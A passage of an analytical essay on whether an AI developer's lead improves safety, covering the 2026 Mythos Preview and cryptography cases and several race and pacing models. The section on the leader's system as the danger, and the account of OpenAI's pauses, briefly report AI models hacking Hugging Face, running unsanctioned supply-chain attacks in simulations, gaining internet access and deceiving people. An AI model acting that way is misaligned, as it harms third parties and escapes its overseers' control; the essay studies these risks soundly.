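Whether the defences work depends on how far the defenders' model is ahead of the attackers' and on whether attack is easier than defence in that field. It also depends on the law, since a program that guards a network may need access to private systems and permission to act without waiting for a person to approve. When models are near a performance ceiling, the leader's model is hardly better than an attacker's, but the leader can still run many more copies.

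A lead should also make oversight easier. While only a few developers can train the most capable models, a government can require each of them to test for dangerous capabilities and can step in quickly when a model causes harm. Cloud companies can help by cutting off customers, as Amazon Web Services did when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. This advantage is temporary. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

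In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. The buffer can start before any model has the capability, as soon as there is a clear forecast of it. People can therefore lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier or by delaying its spread. The preparation window in the earlier formulas starts only when the leader has the capability, so those formulas leave out the time that a good forecast adds, when the danger does not yet exist.

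### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept it from the public because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners would use it to find and repair such flaws. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners came from more than 15 countries, and many of them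 supply power, water, health care or communications.

Outside tests supported Anthropic's judgement that the model was unusually capable. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six longest security tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. A later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, although those networks had no active defences.

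The forecasts were less successful. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview came out far above that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts it about seven months ahead of trend on about fifteen benchmarks combined. Anyone who had planned by the trend would have expected such a model around November, so they lost about seven months of their adaptation buffer.

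Early access helped partners that could repair their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there:

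| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

So maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Even if they made all 629 repairs in the seven months after the April announcement, the other 4,458 would take about four more years at that rate. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because the count can miss repairs that maintainers did not announce, and some of the unreviewed reports may be false alarms. But even after a flaw is patched, users remain exposed until they install the patch.

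The speed of patching has depended more on having enough people than on having the best model. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Businesses with staff to repair their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic now publishes details of a flaw once its disclosure period ends, along with a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can check that nobody altered the record later. The patching problem remains, and the list of unpatched flaws is itself a risk, because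 anyone who stole it would not need a model to find the flaws.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic did not have this capability to itself for long. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also far above the earlier trend. GPT-5.5 completed one of the two simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for the later version of Mythos Preview. TechRadar cites an academic paper in which public models, including GPT-5.5, rediscovered under controlled conditions some of the flaws attributed to Mythos. Rediscovering a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one, but the result suggests at least part of the capability was already available to others.

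Anthropic also ended the restricted period itself. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model with safety restrictions, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Shuts Down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

The US government then ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners with fewer safeguards. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. One order to one company was enough to make both models unavailable, which supports the claim that a few developers are easier to oversee. But defenders lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on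 26 June, while the company was still arranging access for other partners, including foreign ones.

No such order can recall an open-weight model, so the time until an open-weight model gains the capability matters most for misuse. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to five months earlier on its shorter security tasks and about seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A lag of four to seven months from April would put open-weight models at Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made, so the real date may be later. If the usual lag held, open-weight models reached that level while most of the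 reported open-source flaws were still unpatched.

Governments can test an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights, but they may have very little time to respond. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on 16 July, with its weights due out by 27 July, so even an immediate test would have left defenders at most eleven days to prepare.

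The leading companies have nevertheless continued with restricted releases. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging organisations to use what they called the "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Days later, OpenAI announced it would initially limit its Astra model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

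### Weaknesses in encryption

OpenAI and Anthropic did almost everything a leader should do under this argument when their models found flaws in encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models partly to learn what the models could do. Both promptly told the US government, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

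The government issued a public warning on 2 December, advising organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Some other companies knew more than the public did. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirming that the company had received a briefing and could not yet share all the details.

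Replacing the encryption will take much longer than issuing the warning did. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to convert their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The US government this year moved the deadline for its own agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. British guidance asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* adds that some encryption is built into hardware, which owners may have to replace at considerable cost. If other developers are only months behind, most organisations will still be using the old methods when those developers can find the same weaknesses.

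It is already too late to protect some data. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later. If data must stay secret for x years and changing the encryption takes y years, the change has to begin at least x + y years before an attacker can break the old method. Medical records that must stay secret for 20 years, in a system that takes four years to convert, would require 24 years' notice, which is far longer than any lead in AI.

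The secrecy also keeps defenders from knowing which systems to convert first, while a rival laboratory has learned that there is something to find. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend this research, but they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that a halt would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is plausible because the two companies succeeded separately, which also suggests that neither can count on being the only one to know for long.

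Flaws are easiest to deal with in methods that nobody uses yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped find an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures. No working system depended on HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. A lead is especially useful here because the leader can check new methods before the world relies on them.

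### Biology has no patches

Once a software company has fixed a flaw, it can send the fix to millions of computers within days, but there is no comparably quick way to make people immune to a new disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and producing enough for the world took much longer. Even those eleven months are longer than the typical lag between a leading developer's models and the best open-weight models.

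A better model may not help the defender enough either. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The defender's task is harder because a treatment must be safe for patients and arrive in time, while the attacker needs only one agent that works. A leader in such a field could therefore be well ahead of every attacker and still be unable to protect people.

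Preparation therefore has to rely on measures that work against any pathogen. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that cover many viruses, though she presents the list as a non-specialist's sketch. Nearly all of this can start before a dangerous model exists. Access to the model might show which DNA orders to look for, but it would do little to speed up building a vaccine factory.

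A forecast can therefore be more valuable in biology than a long lead. Toner judged that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known threats. Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways to delay a capability's spread, including tighter control of access to compute, for cases where even a forecast would not leave enough time.

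### The price of a longer window

Faster investment lengthens the preparation window only because the leader builds the dangerous system sooner. In the million-fold example, doubling the leader's growth factor gives the leader the system 13 months earlier but does not delay the follower. The longer window therefore helps only if defenders can achieve more once the system exists than before.

A real system may well help defenders prepare, because it shows which attacks to expect and can do some of the defensive work. It can also prompt people to act. Cryptographers had recommended new encryption methods for years because of quantum computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own switch forward by several years only after AI had found actual weaknesses.

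A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose the defences require a fixed amount of work, which defenders do r times as fast once the system exists, and that they will not finish until some time after the follower arrives. If the leader arrives earlier by a time Δ, the defences are ready earlier by

(1 − 1/r) Δ

Let h1 be the hazard (the probability of catastrophe per unit of time) while only the leader has the capability, and h2 the hazard between its spread and the completion of the defences. Assume also that both are small and that the defences, once complete, remove the danger. The earlier arrival adds a risk of h1 Δ and removes h2 (1 − 1/r) Δ. Total risk therefore falls only if

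h1 / h2 < 1 − 1/r

For a leader that arrives 13 months earlier, this gives:

| Speed of defensive work once the system exists | Defences ready earlier by | Total risk falls if h1 is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 month | 9% of h2 |
| Twice as fast | 6.5 months | 50% of h2 |
| 10 times as fast | 12 months | 90% of h2 |

The Firefox figures suggest that AI makes finding flaws about ten times as fast, but defenders also have to repair them. If finding flaws is a tenth of the work and AI speeds up only that part, the whole job goes only 1.1 times as fast. For early arrival to be worthwhile, the leader's own system would then have to be less than a tenth as dangerous as the world after the capability spreads. AI that can also write and test reliable patches would make early arrival much more attractive.

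These figures assume that the leader's extra spending does not help the follower. In the earlier spillover example, the follower arrives about 18 months sooner. Even if defenders work ten times as fast with the real system, their defences are ready only about 15 months sooner, so the world is exposed for more than three months longer after the capability spreads. The leader's early arrival also adds risk without any benefit if the defences would have been ready before the follower anyway.

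*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the broader argument that faster development can lower total risk. In its model, the hazard depends on the level of technology and on how much people sacrifice for safety. Faster growth may raise the hazard at first, but it also shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. If the hazard were 2 percent a year, a ten-year passage through a dangerous stage would carry a total risk of about 18 percent, and a five-year passage about 10 percent. In the model, growth also makes people richer, so they value extra consumption less and become willing to give up more of it for safety.

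The first part of the argument works only if the dangerous stage becomes shorter. If the yearly risk doubles because people have half as long to prepare, passing through the stage in five years is as risky as doing so in ten. Speed also makes no difference if the risk comes from each new system rather than each year. It is particularly doubtful that investment by a single leader shortens the stage, because it makes the stage start earlier, while the end depends on defenders. The start and end move forward together only if defenders can do almost nothing until the system exists.

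### When the leader's system is the danger

The preparation argument is that the leader's model gives warning of what others may do later, but the leader's model can also cause harm itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. A lead of several years over its competitors would not have made Hugging Face any safer from OpenAI's own models.

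There is some evidence that newer models are worse in this respect. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra conducted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so one successful attack can reach many victims. The institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of the institute's routine security tests. A leader has to run such tests to recognise a danger, and the tests themselves carry some risk.

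In the model above, a system that is hard to control raises h1. If the leader's system alone is as dangerous as the capability would be once it spread, building that system sooner raises total risk, however much it speeds up the defenders. Pilz and colleagues add that a model its developer cannot control may be of little use for defence. A careful leader might recognise this and keep the model switched off, but falling costs would still let others build one eventually. The leader's warning would then be useful mainly for persuading others not to build it.

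Toner limits her argument to misuse for a similar reason. Societies have long experience adapting to tools that criminals can also use, but none dealing with machines more capable than people. Safety researchers may still need to study a real system to learn how it fails, and a leader can give them time to do so. But the system already exists during that time, so the value of the extra time depends on how well the leader can contain the system.

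### Resilience instead of restriction

If a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, restricting access can only delay its spread. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Export controls can hinder a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. A ban on a fixed level of capability would have to cover more people every year and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

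Nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison for AI because compute is a much less lasting bottleneck than the enriched uranium they require. Enriched uranium is scarce and can be tracked, which is partly why nuclear weapons have spread slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even with this physical bottleneck, enforcement took decades of diplomacy, an international agency and sometimes military confrontation.

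The alternative is resilience, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that many defences belong outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas an email filter can check the sender and the links. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because many people then depend on the same few systems and a single failure can affect them all.

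The 2026 cases support much of this. In open-source software, the discovery and the warning worked, but defences fell behind because too few people were available to make the repairs. More maintainers and faster installation of patches would have helped no matter who found the flaws, and work on both could have started years earlier. The encryption case is more encouraging because a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had designed it to resist quantum computers, and it also proved useful against a threat from AI.

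Resilience takes time to build, and restricted access can provide some of that time. Toner supports modest delays for this reason, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed for months or years before equivalent open ones appear. But she doubts that any delay will be enough if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

A restricted release also has to leave out most defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing after its June expansion. Each further expansion protects more software but makes it more likely that an attacker gets access through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The companies hope to solve this with safeguards that let a model repair a flaw but not exploit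 it, which is difficult because both tasks begin with finding the flaw.

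## Room for the leader to slow down

A leader can also use its lead to test its current model, find out why the model misbehaves and work on alignment, instead of hurrying to build the next model. Alignment means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. A developer that is six months ahead can pause for six months without falling behind its rivals.

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping, but the total delay is the same. If the follower keeps its usual pace, a leader six months ahead can work at half speed for a year before the follower catches up. By then, the leader's models are six months later than they would have been. The size of the lead therefore limits how long the leader can delay without falling behind. Whether a leader would use that time for safety depends on what it loses by no longer being ahead.

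### Turning a lead into safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

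Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40 percent. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead.

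More teams make the race more dangerous here because they make large leads rarer. The average distance between the best team and the second is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the whole range of capability with two teams and a sixth with five. The formulas give these chances of disaster for an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, which means that capability can vary twice as much as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

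| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information generally raises the risk. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has only an average chance of winning, so it has little reason to gamble, whereas a team that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In some cases, though, information lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if two teams know each other's capability and 78 percent if each knows only its own. Adding teams can even make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom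 wins against many others.

In this model, the leader gives up its entire lead to be safer, for two reasons that may not hold for AI companies. First, finishing far ahead is worth no more than finishing just ahead, so the leader gains nothing by keeping its lead. Second, each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down on condition that the others do the same.

### When a leader stops and waits

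*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Each company's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced company passes it, both face a risk of disaster that can grow with that company's distance above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

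In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing equilibrium", the follower races whenever it is behind. The leader races until it is a certain distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the companies are level and the threshold has reached them, both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its whole lead, partly because a disaster would destroy its own profits and partly because it can expect the follower to hold back once they are level.

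Whether this happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead from the safety threshold:

| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

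The first limit is the extra growth in profit that both companies get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this limit, both earn more by racing, even allowing for disaster. The second limit is the extra growth a company gets from racing against a rival that will race no matter what. If the hazard is between the two limits, both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one example, a leader at the threshold that waits for a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 times its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Waiting lowers its earnings by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep it racing.

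With α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research advances at half the speed of racing. If it advances at nine tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore encourages restraint, because a company that slows to the pace of that research gives up less growth.

A leader may race even in the pacing equilibrium if safety is too far behind. Its existing models remain dangerous during a pause, so a long wait means giving up growth while still risking disaster. A lead is therefore most likely to produce caution if the leader uses it early, before capability gets far ahead of safety. A leader that believes the hazard is low will also race, and its lead protects nobody if that belief is wrong.

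The companies in this model count only their own lost profits. Companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often train AI models months before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to cover this delay by assuming that a new capability stays hidden, and earns nothing, until a fixed time L has passed. Pacing fails whatever the delay if the hazard is low, and can work with any delay if the hazard is high. If the hazard is in between and also has a low enough ceiling, pacing works only when the delay is short.

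A company that promises to slow down can break its promise for a time L before anyone notices. During that time it advances at speed 1 instead of g, the speed of safety research, and gains a secret lead of L(1 − g). If models stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half the speed of racing, the cheater gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't win those three months back. Delays of this kind are realistic, since METR found an Anthropic model that was still unreleased at least three months after its training ended. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and can report on models before their release.

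Information therefore makes restraint easier in this model, although it made the race more dangerous in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in that model had a single attempt, so they could use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Companies that interact repeatedly can use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating. AI companies are closer to this second situation, as long as they get several chances to react before a catastrophe.

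Quick detection is not always enough, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the paper's model, a company that stops can never start again, and the danger comes only from building more advanced systems. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust matters too, because each company may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait until it has seen the other stop.

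The same paper gives a reason not to expect too much restraint from a leader with no competition. When both companies can see each other perfectly, the frontier advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. But even without pressure from rivals, a monopolist keeps building until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain from a better model.

### The prize for being first

A lead gives a company time, but the hope of gaining one makes every company hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the causes of that hurry. In its model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research. A larger share helps it reach the end of the period sooner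 and improves its chance at a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

A laboratory has two reasons to go faster than all three would choose together. The first is the contest, since arriving earlier takes winning chances away from the others. The second is that a catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. Each laboratory's research adds to a shared hazard, but when it weighs the cost of speed it counts only one third of the hazard that a common increase in speed would add. Gan expresses the effect as a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that makes one more month of delay worthwhile:

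racing: N r + κ (N − 1) π

common rule: r

In an example with three laboratories (N = 3), the monthly discount rate r, which measures the loss from waiting, is 0.25 percent. Each month of head start gives an advantage of κ = 0.075 in the contest, and the prize makes up half of everything at stake (π = 0.5). With these values, a racing laboratory accepts another month of waiting only if it removes about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. Under a rule that binds all three, they would wait another month if it removed 0.25 points. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the contest and 0.5 from the shared hazard.

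In Gan's model, the racing laboratories finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. The rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, nearly halting it. Most of the remaining progress depends on Gan's assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months.

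The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 18 months, from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the contest's strength so that the laboratories choose to spend half their compute on research. That share is plausible, since it is close to OpenAI's in 2025. But because the model was built to reproduce a fast and dangerous race, it is not evidence that the real race is that fast or that dangerous. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

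Gan also reports a version with a starting risk of 25 percent. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, and by the paper's formula the takeoff takes about 48 months. Racing laboratories still move much faster than they would if they chose a pace together, but the contest explains less of the difference. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk when the starting risk is 75 percent, and 69 percent when it is 25 percent. If the shared-hazard problem is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 and 20 percent of the gap, respectively. The finding that the prize is the main cause of racing therefore depends on a high assumed risk and partly on the order of the calculation.

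The contest also shows how much a leader would lose by using its slack. In Gan's model, a laboratory one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent without the lead. The prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps anyway, so giving up the year lowers the leader's expected payoff by about a quarter. A leader that counts only this payoff would need to expect a large gain in safety before giving up the year, such as a rise in the chance of survival from 60 to 80 percent. If it thought the total risk was below about 25 percent, it would keep its lead even if giving up the year would remove all of the risk.

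In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader is willing to give up some of its lead for safety because only finishing first matters. A leader that earns more for each extra month of lead has a reason to keep it. A lead therefore helps safety most when the prize depends little on the lead's size, or when the leader cares about more than its own profits.

### The number of developers

In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each of them race harder:

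| Laboratories | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the last row, a laboratory spends 95 percent of its compute on research and reserves 5 percent for safety, which leaves nothing to serve customers. This shows a weakness in Gan's model, which assumes that customers bring in no income during the takeoff. Real companies need that income to pay for their chips. The table also assumes that the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, each may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

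Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and let each firm divide its share between speed and safety. When more firms split the same resources, more goes to speed, and the risk of disaster if someone succeeds rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper, Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

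Whether more compute raises or lowers the risk depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources for each firm always bring powerful AI sooner. They may also lower the risk in a market with few firms, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but they raise it in a crowded market. The suggestion by Gundlach and colleagues that heavy investment could improve safety is therefore more plausible for an industry with two or three serious competitors than for one with ten.

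Sharing research can also reduce the pressure, as mergers can. Gan shows that the race disappears if every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so the laboratory bears the full hazard it adds and slows to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would be less prompt or less complete. A company that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private still has its original reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, so the companies would give up part of their country's lead to end the race at home.

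### What leaders did in 2026

OpenAI paused work on frontier models twice in 2026. Axios reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

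The pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop, but they only weakly support the slack argument. Each lasted about two weeks or less, a small part of even a four-month lead, and the second was a response to a specific failure. OpenAI also had no clear lead over Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It was apparently able to stop briefly without one, and nothing suggests that it would have stopped for longer with a larger lead.

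Anthropic has proposed something more lasting. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes deceive people, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly.

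In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. These limits include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

The second essay also acknowledges much of the conflict between holding a lead and racing for one. Anthropic's strategy is to raise industry standards by example. Amodei writes that this works best for the company in front, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company makes such sacrifices only sometimes, and that its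 example encourages others to race for more powerful AI as well as for better standards. The objection is strong because Amodei himself says a company can have some influence on standards without leading.

### How much delay the lead over China allows

If all American companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to another, and their lead over China would limit how long the slowdown could last. Amodei accepts this limit. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. All of these would lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown.

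The American lead is shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which fits ChinaTalk's estimate. The forecasters add that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, which would cover only the lower end of Amodei's range. Even the proposed law could soon exhaust the lead if its wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every new generation of models, since two or three waits would take up six months.

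The benefit of a year's delay depends on how the laboratories use it. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, a common rule that can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months lowers the risk only from 75 to 47 percent, because the laboratories still give safety research their usual 5 percent of compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a single laboratory that spends the year using all its compute for safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken without the delay. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of its compute takes only an eighth, and the laboratory can spend the rest on safety. With the same 12 months of delay, the risk falls to 8 percent.

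That result requires safety research to be fairly productive. The most advanced model in the scenario starts about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months by Gan's fitted value when all compute goes to safety, so the halvings would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as that, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured its real productivity. The 8 percent policy would also leave customers without service for the first two years, and it is hard to imagine a company that depends on revenue and investors choosing this.

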